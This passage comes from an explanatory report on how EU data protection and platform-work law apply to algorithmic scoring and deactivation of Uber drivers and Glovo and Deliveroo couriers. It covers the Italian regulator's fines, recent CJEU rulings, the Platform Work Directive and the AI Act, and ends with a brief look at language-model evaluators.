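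Two such drivers still have the same data protection rights against the same software, which makes the GDPR a convenient basis for a collective claim. In September 2026, MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reported one by a Dutch foundation, Stichting WIE International. The foundation is suing on behalf of everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom.

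The foundation WIE International argues that Uber's software sets each driver's pay and allocates rides without human intervention, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. It also alleges that Uber had no valid legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, and that Uber sent such data to the United States for more than two years without the required safeguards. It wants Uber to stop the automated decisions, destroy the data used for them and compensate the drivers. These claims appear in an extract from its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*.

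The loss estimates also come from the claimant. The foundation hired the economic consultancy Oxera, which concluded in a preliminary report that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. For the United Kingdom, it put the share at 66.7% and the average loss at £5,337. The averages seem to cover only the drivers who lost income, and about half of the Dutch drivers did not, so it would be wrong to multiply them by the number of all Uber drivers. The trip data came from access requests, and drivers who request their data may well be those who already suspect that they are earning less.

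The estimates do show a practical use for the right of access. A single driver can see that their pay has fallen since last year but can't easily tell whether the software, the season or more competition caused it. An economist can test these explanations using pooled trip records from many drivers, and Uber can challenge the result with its own, much larger dataset.

The case also raises a harder problem than the deactivations did, because Uber could ask trained employees to review every closed account, but nobody can review every ride offer and fare while a passenger waits. If Article 22 covers these decisions, as the appeal court's 2023 judgments suggest, Uber will need one of the article's exceptions, most obviously that automation is necessary for its contract with the driver. The foundation maintains that no exception applies. Even if the court sides with Uber on this, drivers could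 still ask for a human to review the software's decisions about their rides and pay.

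## Italy's data protection authority inspects Glovo and Deliveroo, from 2021

The judges in Amsterdam had to work out how Uber's software operated from what the company and the drivers told them, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can inspect a company's systems itself. Its inspectors can visit offices, have staff log in to the systems, and copy documents and data, and anyone who lies to them risks prosecution. Between June 2021 and November 2024 the Garante decided three cases against delivery platforms, two against Foodinho (Glovo's Italian company) and one against Deliveroo Italy, with fines totalling just over €10 million. At Foodinho the inspectors obtained the components of the company's score and their weights, information that Deliveroo never gave the court in Bologna about its own.

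### Glovo's score in 2019

The inspectors visited Foodinho on 16 and 17 July 2019, and a lawyer at Glovo's head office in Barcelona took part by phone. They found a spreadsheet with couriers' scores from 0 to 100. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) lists the score's five components, based on each courier's last 50 orders. Work at high-demand times and "productivity" counted for 35% each, customer feedback for 15%, the number of orders delivered for 10%, and feedback from restaurants and shops for 5%.

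Couriers with higher scores saw the calendar of slots earlier. Foodinho kept some places in each slot open to everyone, to avoid penalising new couriers too much, but it did not say how many.

Productivity depended on whether couriers checked in on time and took the orders they were offered. According to a Glovo document that Spain's data protection authority had collected and passed on, an order counted as refused if the courier did not accept it within 30 seconds, unless he had switched on automatic assignment. This rule counted a refusal even when the courier was riding through heavy traffic with his phone in his pocket. In Spain, Desiderio had refused eight orders in 2017 without any effect on his score, so Glovo either changed its rules or used different ones in different countries.

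Customers who gave a thumbs-down chose from a list of complaints, but only complaints that the courier was unprofessional or had not transported the goods properly lowered the score. Slow delivery did not count, which was sensible, since the restaurant might have been late. But "unprofessional" can cover almost anything, including a customer's dislike of a courier's accent. Positive feedback added nothing. Each complaint from a restaurant or shop apparently removed a fifth of the component based on their feedback, so five complaints in 50 orders reduced it to zero.

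The Garante found that the score was a solely automated decision with a significant effect on couriers. Foodinho objected that people had chosen the components and weights, but those choices set how couriers in general were scored, and nobody looked at an individual courier before the software moved him down the queue.

The Garante accepted that the system was necessary for Foodinho's contract with its couriers, one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The company still had to offer couriers human review and a way to object. Foodinho pointed to its chat, email address and help desks, but the Garante saw no evidence that these channels served that purpose, or that couriers knew they could object. Staff could correct a score after a complaint about negative feedback, but feedback was only one of the many kinds of data in the score. A courier who refused an order because his bike chain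 had broken had no established way to get that refusal removed.

The Garante also found that Foodinho had no procedure for checking whether the results were accurate or discriminatory. The Bologna judge, by contrast, had held that Deliveroo's rule put strikers at a disadvantage. Nardocci (2021) places the Garante's 2021 decisions in the wake of the Bologna ruling. That is fair with regard to their concern with equality, but the inspectors had gathered their evidence at Foodinho seventeen months before the ruling.

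Glovo used a separate algorithm, Jarvis, to assign orders among logged-in couriers. The Garante asked how Jarvis worked and how it interacted with the score. Foodinho named some of the data Jarvis used, including a courier's location and type of vehicle, but never fully answered.

The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). The legal maximum was €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher (*Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*), so the fine was at most 13% of that maximum. A Milan court annulled the decision on appeal in April 2022, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, and the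 Garante's decision became final.

### The Deliveroo decision

On 22 July 2021 the Garante fined Deliveroo Italy €2.5 million over its handling of about 8,000 riders' data (Willkie's *Italian data protection authority imposes €2.5 million fine on food delivery company* (2021)). JD Supra reports that the regulator found the company had not been transparent enough about the algorithms it used for booking shifts and assigning orders, and ordered periodic checks that their results were correct and accurate.

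Deliveroo's fine was 50 times the damages awarded in Bologna and came to about €310 per rider, though none of it went to the riders. The company had stopped using its score for priority booking almost nine months earlier.

To find the problem in the Bologna case, someone has to ask who misses sessions and why, and then compare what happens to them. An accuracy check alone would not have revealed it, because a rider who struck on two evenings had missed two sessions, and Deliveroo's software could have calculated the percentage correctly.

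### Sebastian Galassi's account

Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old Glovo courier, died after a collision with a car while making a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. On 3 October Glovo sent a message to his account saying that it sometimes had to act when a user "does not behave correctly", and that it had deactivated his account for failure to comply with its terms and conditions. His family read the message and gave the text to the press, according to Brave New Europe's *My life is worth more than a sandwich*. On 5 October couriers in Florence went on strike over his death, with the slogan "Enough of dying for a delivery" (ANSA's *Rider morto* (2022)).

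A person closed the dead worker's account, although the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, describes the case as an automated system that sent a dead worker a termination email. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) details the sequence of events, which inspectors reconstructed from internal messages and interviews. Glovo managers learned of the death from a news report on the afternoon of 2 October. At 9:01 the next morning, an operations manager told an employee to do "as for the others" and disable the account. The employee did so by hand. The system required him to pick a category, and he picked "other" because death was not listed. The change of status then triggered the standard termination email, which was the same for every category.

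Foodinho blamed human error. The Garante rejected this because the software had worked as configured, sending that message after every change of status. The employee did not know how the system generated the emails, since the parent company in Spain handled that. The Garante inferred from the words "as for the others" that Foodinho had followed the same procedure before in similar, if not identical, situations.

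Glovo failed here to give a true explanation. Foodinho said it had closed Galassi's account so that other people could not use it, which is a good reason, but it told him, and in effect his family, that he had broken the rules. Nobody was judging his conduct, so Glovo did not ignore any reason he had for it.

The message was also misleading for living couriers. Foodinho blocked 53,861 accounts in 2022, for reasons such as an expired document or a courier holding too much cash from customers. Foodinho said it sent the standard message at every change of status, in addition to the specific notice. A courier who only needed to upload a new document therefore presumably also got a message that accused him of breaking the terms and gave no indication that he could get his account back.

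Foodinho argued that the GDPR does not protect the dead. The Garante answered that Italian law lets relatives and others exercise a dead person's data rights in some circumstances, and that in any case its inquiry concerned all couriers. The Garante had opened the inquiry on its own initiative after the press reports. Italy's financial police, the Guardia di Finanza, visited Foodinho in December 2022 and twice in 2023. When Galassi died, the Milan court's annulment of the 2021 decision still stood.

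### One courier's score in Florence

By the time of the new inspections, Glovo had switched to the four-component score that the Palermo court examined. Each component ran from 0 to 5, and the weights varied by city. The table compares the 2019 weights with those Glovo had applied to Galassi in Florence, and includes the score of an imaginary Florence courier, Karim.

| Component | Weight in 2019 | Weight in Florence | Karim's value (0 to 5) | Contribution to his score |
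|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% | 4 | 1.80 |
| Customer feedback | 15% | 33% | 3 | 0.99 |
| High-demand slots | 35% | 17% | 2 | 0.34 |
| Missed bookings ("no-shows") | part of productivity | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Productivity | 35% | none | | |
| Restaurant and shop feedback | 5% | none | | |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | **3.38** |

Karim's values are relative to those of other couriers. If the lowest customer rating in the city is 4 and the highest is 5, the software stretches that range to run from 0 to 5, so Karim's 4.6 becomes 3 and a colleague's 4.0 becomes 0. Glovo then adjusted the total in the same way and gave more weight to recent work. The calculation here leaves out both steps.

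Suppose Karim works on Saturday at lunchtime and joins a strike that evening without cancelling his dinner slots. His value for no-shows falls from 5 to, say, 3, which lowers his score by 0.10. He also misses half of the week's high-demand hours, which were generally three at dinner on Saturday and three on Sunday. If his value for those hours falls from 2 to 1, his score drops by another 0.17. He has also delivered fewer orders, and if his value for orders falls from 4 to 3.8, he loses 0.09. In total his score drops by 0.36 to 3.02, and only 0.10 of the drop comes from the component that measures absences.

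This weakens Foodinho's defence in Palermo, where it stressed that no-shows made up only 5% of the score. Couriers could cancel a slot up to one minute before it started without a no-show, a far shorter notice period than Deliveroo's 24 hours. But Karim would still have lost 0.26 if he had cancelled. The strike over Galassi's death was on a Wednesday, so it probably lowered couriers' scores less than a weekend strike would have. Taking a whole day off may also have lowered scores less than taking an evening off, because Glovo counted the last 28 days on which a courier had used the platform.

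Customer feedback had more than twice its 2019 weight, and stretching the rating scale magnified small differences. If prejudice led customers to rate foreign couriers 0.2 lower on average, those couriers would lose a full point on the stretched scale and 0.33 from their scores. Karim would lose less than that through the no-show component if he missed every slot he had booked.

Foodinho told its couriers that it had found no risk of discrimination, because the score did not take protected characteristics into account even indirectly. The Garante thought it obvious that customers' perceptions of a courier could produce discriminatory effects, and shared the Palermo judge's concern about delivery metrics. It based this on how the score works. Comparing the ratings of couriers who deliver equally fast would be a stronger test, but it requires access to the platform's data.

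Inspection also showed that the local company, Foodinho, knew little about its own software. In July 2023 the inspectors found a variable called "rating" in the courier app's data, and Foodinho's staff first said they did not know what it meant. The company later said that the variable was left over from an older version, gave every courier a fixed 4.5 and had no effect. It removed the variable in January 2024.

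A group of IT experts had also reported Glovo to the Garante, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* reports that analysis of the app's network traffic showed it sharing couriers' data with undisclosed third parties. Outsiders can do this kind of analysis without entering a company's offices, but it shows only what data leaves the phone, not how the company's servers weigh a missed shift.

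### Blocks, refusals and human review

Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022, about 17 a day. It told the inspectors that when it suspected a courier of fraud or another breach, it suspended his account and emailed him, giving him six days to reply. Foodinho said that if he did not reply, it closed the account. If he did, the operations team read his answer and decided whether to reinstate him.

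In principle this lets couriers give their reasons, which neither the score nor Deliveroo's booking system did. The deadline is its weak point, because a courier who spent those six days in hospital would lose his account, although he could ask for it back later. The total number of deactivations does not show how often a reply changed the outcome. Uber had failed to give the court in Amsterdam the same figure.

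Most of the grounds Foodinho described for temporary blocks were administrative, such as an expired licence, where a courier's reasons rarely matter. Software sent the notice, and staff checked the documents the courier supplied.

Couriers' reasons mattered more when the software ended a slot, which it did automatically if a courier did not check in, left the area, turned off location tracking or lost the connection. Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, replied that the courier lost only the slot, not the account. But a courier whose phone died would lose the same pay as one who switched it off to go home.

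Facial recognition was worse because Glovo's own errors could get couriers blocked. The app sometimes asked couriers for a selfie to show that nobody else was using their account. When bugs closed the app during the check, the system recorded a failed attempt. Foodinho admitted that this could have led to unjustified blocks. It suspended the checks in July 2022 and brought them back in 2023.

The company also said that refusing orders no longer affected a courier's score or account. An Italian law in force since November 2019 forbids platforms to exclude workers, or reduce their opportunities to work, for refusing jobs. The inspectors nevertheless found "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" among the possible grounds for blocking an account. Foodinho said it did not use these grounds in Italy. But it defended its ability to withdraw what it called the "guaranteed" for a slot, presumably a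 minimum payment, when couriers handed orders back.

Foodinho's strangest argument was that people meaningfully supervised the score, partly because staff often increased the number of places in a slot by hand. Extra places help couriers who would otherwise have missed out, but adding them doesn't involve looking at anyone's score. An employee could do it without noticing that a courier's rating had collapsed because of one hostile customer.

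### The 2024 orders and what followed

The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 over the data of more than 35,000 couriers (University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*). The fine was roughly €140 per courier, about the same as in 2021, although this was a second offence. Foodinho also had to rewrite its messages, have trained staff check the algorithms' decisions (QuotidianoPiù), and prevent improper and discriminatory uses of customer feedback (Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, 2024).

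In February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, Foodinho deleted "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" from its systems and proposed to stop rescaling couriers' values against those of the rest of the fleet. This would make a score easier to understand, because it would no longer change with other couriers' results. The company also drafted a separate message for accidents and a new one for changes of status. When the Garante decided the case, Foodinho was using neither message, and both existed only in English.

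Meanwhile, Italian labour courts were enforcing a 2022 law that requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that manage them. Foodinho gave couriers no such notice between August 2022 and May 2023, and at least 7,405 people started working for it without one. In 2023 a Palermo court found that people were involved, if at all, only in entering data or starting the system, and that software made the final decision. In March 2024 a Turin court held that the score was fully automated and that the notice Foodinho had since issued was inadequate.

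The booking score may now matter less. In *Free login di Glovo*, the grassroots union USB criticizes a new system under which, it says, Glovo gives priority to the many new couriers it keeps recruiting and to those with cars or motorbikes, leaving cyclists without an income. If the union's account is right, the software that assigns orders now does much of what the score used to do. Foodinho never fully explained that software to the inspectors in 2019.

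USB's *Nuovo anno, stesso sfruttamento* (2026) also reports that Glovo told a Milan court in early 2026 that it had deleted couriers' shift data. The union calls this an attempt to destroy evidence of employment. Glovo might present it as compliance, because the Garante had found in 2021 that Foodinho kept couriers' data for too long. Both could be true. Workers need old records to show how a platform treated them, but the data protection law that lets them request those records also bars the company from keeping them longer than necessary.

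## European rules on explanation and human review, 2023 to 2026

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023), eight months after the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's fraud checks. The CJEU's answers to national courts' questions about EU law bind other courts that face the same question. In February 2025 it ruled on what an explanation of such a decision has to contain. Both cases were about credit scores. Between the two rulings, the EU adopted a directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026.

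### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. It predicts a person's behaviour from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender rejected a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

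In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks turn down almost every consumer whose score is too low. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, nobody could have explained it to OQ, the rejected applicant. The credit agency SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have explained a score that it had not calculated.

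The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company needs to qualify for one of the article's exceptions before it starts scoring people. The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether SCHUFA qualified for one. That court had serious doubts about the German law on which SCHUFA might rely.

In delivery work, the closest parallel is a subcontractor that employs couriers and relies on a platform's score. Suppose the subcontractor dismisses every courier whom the platform scores below 3. It cannot explain a score it did not calculate. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the platform itself owes the courier an explanation and can no longer answer that the subcontractor made the decision.

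It is less certain that the ruling covers decisions made within a single company. Uber's software flagged drivers and its own employees closed the accounts, so the company had all the information, unlike the bank in OQ's case. But the judges also worried that companies would avoid Article 22 by calling a score a preparatory step, and that can happen within one company too. If employees closed 490 of 500 flagged accounts, the flag would work much like a low score at a German bank, but if they closed 250, it would be hard to argue that the software had decided. The CJEU did not set a percentage. One driver lost in Amsterdam because an Uber employee had interviewed him. If the ruling covers such cases, he could have asked how often these interviews changed the outcome.

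### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had reached that rating, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had not done so. The agency had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

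Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, thought the agency had done enough. CK went to court again, and the court's expert listed what the agency owed her, including the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. To let her check this information, the agency would also have had to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

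The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result in the person's own case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

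This would have worked well for Karim, the imaginary Glovo courier in Florence who went on strike one Saturday evening. Glovo could have told him that his score was 3.02 and would have been 3.38 if he had worked, which would have been more useful to him than the list of weights alone.

The words "actually applied" also meant that the agency had to explain the difference between the good score it sent CK and the bad one behind the refusal. Desiderio, the Glovo courier in Madrid, was in a similar position. The company told him it had removed his slots during his illness, but his score still fell from 4.8 to 1. Under this ruling he could demand to know how Glovo had arrived at 1, if the score was a solely automated decision that significantly affected him.

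The CJEU linked the explanation to the person's right to be heard, reasoning that people could not properly comment on or contest an automated decision without understanding how the software reached its result. But it did not discuss what a company must do with the person's answer. The message that told Marta, the imaginary courier with a fever, why she lost four points would probably satisfy the CJEU, although the platform never considered her illness.

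The ruling is stricter on trade secrets than the Dutch judgments are. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains this in plain terms. If Uber called its undisclosed limit for cancellation fees a trade secret today, it would have to show the limit to the court, and the judge could check whether the software should have flagged the driver.

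### A missed shift under the Platform Work Directive

CK won her case in 2019 but was still waiting for a proper explanation in 2025. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, gives platforms two weeks to answer a worker who asks for a review. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's rules as the EU's first algorithmic-transparency duties, although the GDPR already contained some.

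The directive is broader than Article 22 in that it covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform cannot avoid it by having an employee approve what the software proposes. Most of its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. It also creates a rebuttable presumption of employment, similar to Spain's but not limited to delivery.

Suppose Marta's platform uses Deliveroo's old timetable, which freezes scores on Sunday, opens the booking calendar on Monday and counts the previous 14 days. Marta misses her shift on Saturday the 5th and loses four points on Sunday the 6th.

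The platform should have told Marta about the score in writing by her first working day. The document must cover the main parameters, their relative importance, how a courier's behaviour influences decisions, and the grounds on which the platform restricts or closes accounts. Marta would therefore have known that missed shifts lower her score, though perhaps not by how much, since "relative importance" need not mean exact weights. Her representatives can get a more detailed version before the platform introduces or changes the system.

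The platform may not use automated systems to infer a courier's health, disability or union membership, or to predict whether she will exercise rights such as collective action. It may not process her private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives, or any data on her emotional or psychological state. It may not collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work. Software that noticed Marta's absences on several Mondays and marked her as probably chronically ill would break these rules, and so would an app that checked whether she was at home on Saturday.

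A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, and any decision "of equivalent detriment". If the platform wanted to block Marta after a third missed shift, software could propose it but an employee would have to decide. There is some evidence that platforms often block the wrong people. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once through an algorithm, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those workers. The cleared workers were about one in seven of everyone surveyed, though conditions in Texas may differ from those in Europe.

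It is less clear whether software may deduct Marta's four points by itself. The directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Marta could argue that a later booking time is such a limit. The platform could reply that the directive elsewhere lists access to assignments among the things automated systems decide, and regulates those systems without banning them. The platform's reading seems better for small changes, because Marta's would make automatic ranking practically impossible, and lawmakers would probably have said so if they had wanted to rule it out. But according to Antonio Prisco, a rider who fell from Deliveroo's first band to its third could lose almost all his hours, which is hard to distinguish from a suspension.

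The directive requires that the people who oversee automated systems have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects them from dismissal for doing so. It does not define what an employee must do for a review to be more than symbolic, which is all the Amsterdam appeal court found human review at Uber to be.

**Explanation and written statement.** Marta can ask for an oral or written explanation of the four points, and the platform must give her a contact person to discuss the facts with. This is her first chance to tell anyone about the fever. The contact person must be competent to discuss the decision but does not need the power to change it. If the platform blocks her, it must also send her a written statement of its grounds by the day the block takes effect. Glovo's standard message to Sebastian Galassi would not meet this requirement, because it cited a breach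 of the terms when the actual ground was his death. But the directive does not require the platform to hear Marta before it blocks her, so she may lose several days' work before anyone reads her side.

**Review and correction.** Marta, or a representative acting for her, may also ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If she asks on Monday the 7th, the reply is due by Monday the 21st. Her absence affects the calendars that open on the 7th and the 14th but no longer counts by the 21st. If the platform takes the full two weeks, it could agree with her entirely without restoring any of her shifts.

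If the decision infringed Marta's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, including changing the system if appropriate. The directive requires the correction within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If this means the original decision, the platform would have to correct her score by the 20th, one day before its reply to her is due. Lawmakers may have meant the outcome of the review, and national laws will need to clarify this.

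The outcome then depends on whether the platform infringed one of Marta's rights. If she is an employee, sick leave probably protects her. If she has a disability and the fever was part of it, discrimination law protects her. A self-employed courier with ordinary flu is in a weaker position, because the Bologna ruling left it unclear whether discrimination law covers flu. The directive obliges the platform to answer Marta, but not to accept a fever as a good reason for missing a shift. The platform could meet that duty by telling her, on time and in detail, that it counts every missed shift.

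The right to explanation and review excludes self-employed workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online intermediaries, which has its own rules on complaints. Platforms that insist their drivers are independent businesses have an incentive to argue that this exclusion covers those drivers.

### Reasons as sensitive data

To treat Marta fairly, the platform would need to know that she was ill, and illness is health data. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing health data and data that reveal a person's union membership or beliefs. Its exceptions include explicit consent, a law that serves a substantial public interest, and duties under employment law. An employer who files a sick note normally relies on the employment law exception.

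Article 22 of the GDPR allows software to use health data to excuse sick couriers without human involvement only with explicit consent or under a public-interest law. The preamble of the Platform Work Directive rules out consent because couriers depend on the platform and cannot freely refuse. A member state would therefore have to pass a law that allowed automated excuses for illness and included safeguards.

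Strikes raise the same problem. The Bologna judge protected strikers from the score by treating a strike as an expression of personal beliefs. If that is right, a list of couriers who went on strike on Saturday starts to look like a record of their beliefs, and it may also reveal who belongs to a union. That reasoning makes it riskier for the platform to record who went on strike.

This conflict is real but smaller than it first appears, because the directive forbids platforms to use data to infer that a courier is ill, but does not forbid an employee to read an email in which Marta says so. Automated systems may not process data about her emotional or psychological state at all, even if she volunteers them. If the platform built a form for excuses into its scoring software, a courier with flu might be able to use it, but the rule, though meant to protect vulnerable workers, would exclude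 a courier who had stayed at home with depression.

Deliveroo argued in Bologna that it did not want to know why riders stayed away. A platform could now argue that the directive's data bans prevent it from knowing. This is a better argument, but it doesn't justify penalising absences. The bans apply to automated systems, so an employee can still hear the courier's reasons. No rule requires a platform to count absences, so a company that cannot find out whether an absence was protected can leave it out of the score.

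The restrictions also complicate the checks that the directive requires. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives. That means comparing sick or striking couriers with the rest, but the platform's records show only absences, not the reasons for them. Biber notes a similar problem in automated public services, where a system's data may be insufficient or wrong. An anonymous union survey would probably provide better data than the platform could collect.

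### Four ways to take reasons into account

A platform that wants to comply with both data protection and discrimination law has roughly four options. They differ mainly in what a courier must reveal and what the software stores.

| Option | Courier with a fever | Courier on strike | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee hears the courier | explains the illness to the company | tells the company about the strike | a corrected score |
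| A broad category in the app | ticks "protected absence" | ticks the same box | the tick |
| Proof from a third party | needs a doctor | needs a union or similar body | a confirmation |
| No penalty for absence | does nothing | does nothing | nothing about the cause |

Hearing couriers individually is the most flexible option, because an employee can deal with cases nobody foresaw. The cost, which is the usual objection, does not look prohibitive for a company with 8,000 couriers, about as many as Deliveroo had in Italy in 2019. If each courier reported one absence a month and an employee spent ten minutes on each report, the work would take about 1,330 hours a month, or eight full-time employees. Ten minutes is a guess, and disputed cases would take longer. The more serious objection is the Palermo judge's ruling that a company may not require strikers to announce themselves individually.

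A box for a broad category such as "protected absence" reveals less, because the platform cannot normally tell whether a courier is ill, disabled, caring for a child, recovering from an accident or on strike. This protection is weaker during a strike. If five couriers tick the box on an ordinary Saturday and 50 tick it on a strike day, about 45 of the 50 are probably strikers, so each tick has a roughly 90% chance of coming from a striker. Couriers might also tick the box after oversleeping, and the platform would have to ask for proof or accept some cheating. It is also uncertain whether software may act on the tick by itself, since courts could treat it as health data.

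With third-party proof, someone other than the platform knows why the courier was absent. Italian employees already have something like this for illness. Doctors send sick notes to the social security institute, and employers see the dates but not the diagnosis. Self-employed couriers would need a new system. It would be of little use for a one-day fever, since few people see a doctor for that, and couriers who organise a strike without a union would have nobody to vouch for them.

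Dropping the penalty avoids the whole problem, though Saturday evenings may then cost more to staff. A cheaper compromise is to ignore a few absences. Giulia, the imaginary Deliveroo rider, missed three of 20 sessions, two because of a strike, so her reliability was 85%. If the company ignored every rider's first two absences, her reliability would be 95%, without anyone having to ask why she was absent. A courier whose chronic illness makes him miss five sessions would still need an employee who can correct his score.

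An allowance for absences, with an employee to hear the remaining cases, looks like the best option for a platform that insists on scoring attendance. Most couriers would never have to reveal why they were absent, and staff would hear far fewer cases. It would still make sense to leave union strike days out of the score, because strikers would otherwise use up allowance they might later need for illness.

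### The deadline of 2 December 2026

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia adopted the directive in time, according to the Hungarian journalist Haász (2026), summarising an EUobserver report. Two days earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed the same countries except Lithuania. As recently as mid-October, Thoughts of European's blog post *Zero for 27* (2026) had reported that the directive was not fully in force anywhere.

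The other 23 countries are at different stages. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met parts of the directive. About ten more had finished consultations or published work plans. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the start of December, and France's labour minister had said that France would be late. Spain and the Netherlands, where courts had done much to define couriers' and drivers' rights, also missed the deadline.

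On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can eventually ask the CJEU to fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine on Uber was about 24 times as high, so the threat to a large government is modest. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, Stawiska (2026) reports in EUobserver's *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Governments cannot use the directive to justify reducing workers' existing protection, but they could present a cut as a separate reform.

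Couriers in countries that are late to adopt the directive still have some protection. Directives bind governments, so these workers generally cannot use it to sue a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The GDPR and the CJEU's interpretations of it apply directly in every EU country. In a case against Uber today, a driver in Rotterdam can therefore rely on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but probably not on the directive's two-week deadline for a review.

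Italy started from a stronger position than most because of its 2019 rules on platform work and its 2022 law on automated systems. For individual couriers, the main rights the directive obliged it to add were a human decision on any block, a written statement by the day of the block, and a review with a reply within two weeks. Had these applied in 2022, Foodinho would have had to give a written statement to the thousands of couriers whose accounts it deactivated that year.

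### The AI Act and worker management

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if companies use them to recruit people, to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

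The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if a human took the final decision, so it avoids the narrow reading of the GDPR that the Amsterdam appeal court adopted. However, it does not include a right to be heard, so an employer can describe its software's role accurately without asking why the worker was absent.

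These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, in the same package as its proposed changes to the GDPR. Companies would need to confirm the later date in the Act's current text before relying on it. The Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes, has applied since February 2025.

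Even once the AI Act's duties apply, they may not cover the simplest scores. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Deliveroo's reliability index was a simple percentage, so a platform could probably bring it back without falling under the Act. The platform would still have to comply with the Platform Work Directive, which covers automated systems whether or not they use AI.

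## Automated evaluators that can read a person's reasons, 2023 to 2026

The systems in the court cases counted events such as logins, refusals and cancellation fees. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process a courier's own account of what happened, which none of those systems could have done. If Marta, the imaginary courier with a fever, wrote that she was in bed with a temperature of 39, a model could classify her message as illness, check it against the platform's rules and restore her four lost points within seconds. This weakens the platforms' best argument for ignoring reasons, which was that checking them costs too much.

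But the model would have no evidence of Marta's fever beyond her own claim. If a colleague who had gone to a concert sent the same sentence, the model would have to treat the two alike. A more capable model would not help, because the messages would be identical. A model would need location data and call logs as well as messages to tell apart Amina and Ruben, the imaginary drivers with identical cancellation figures.

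### Where companies already use such systems

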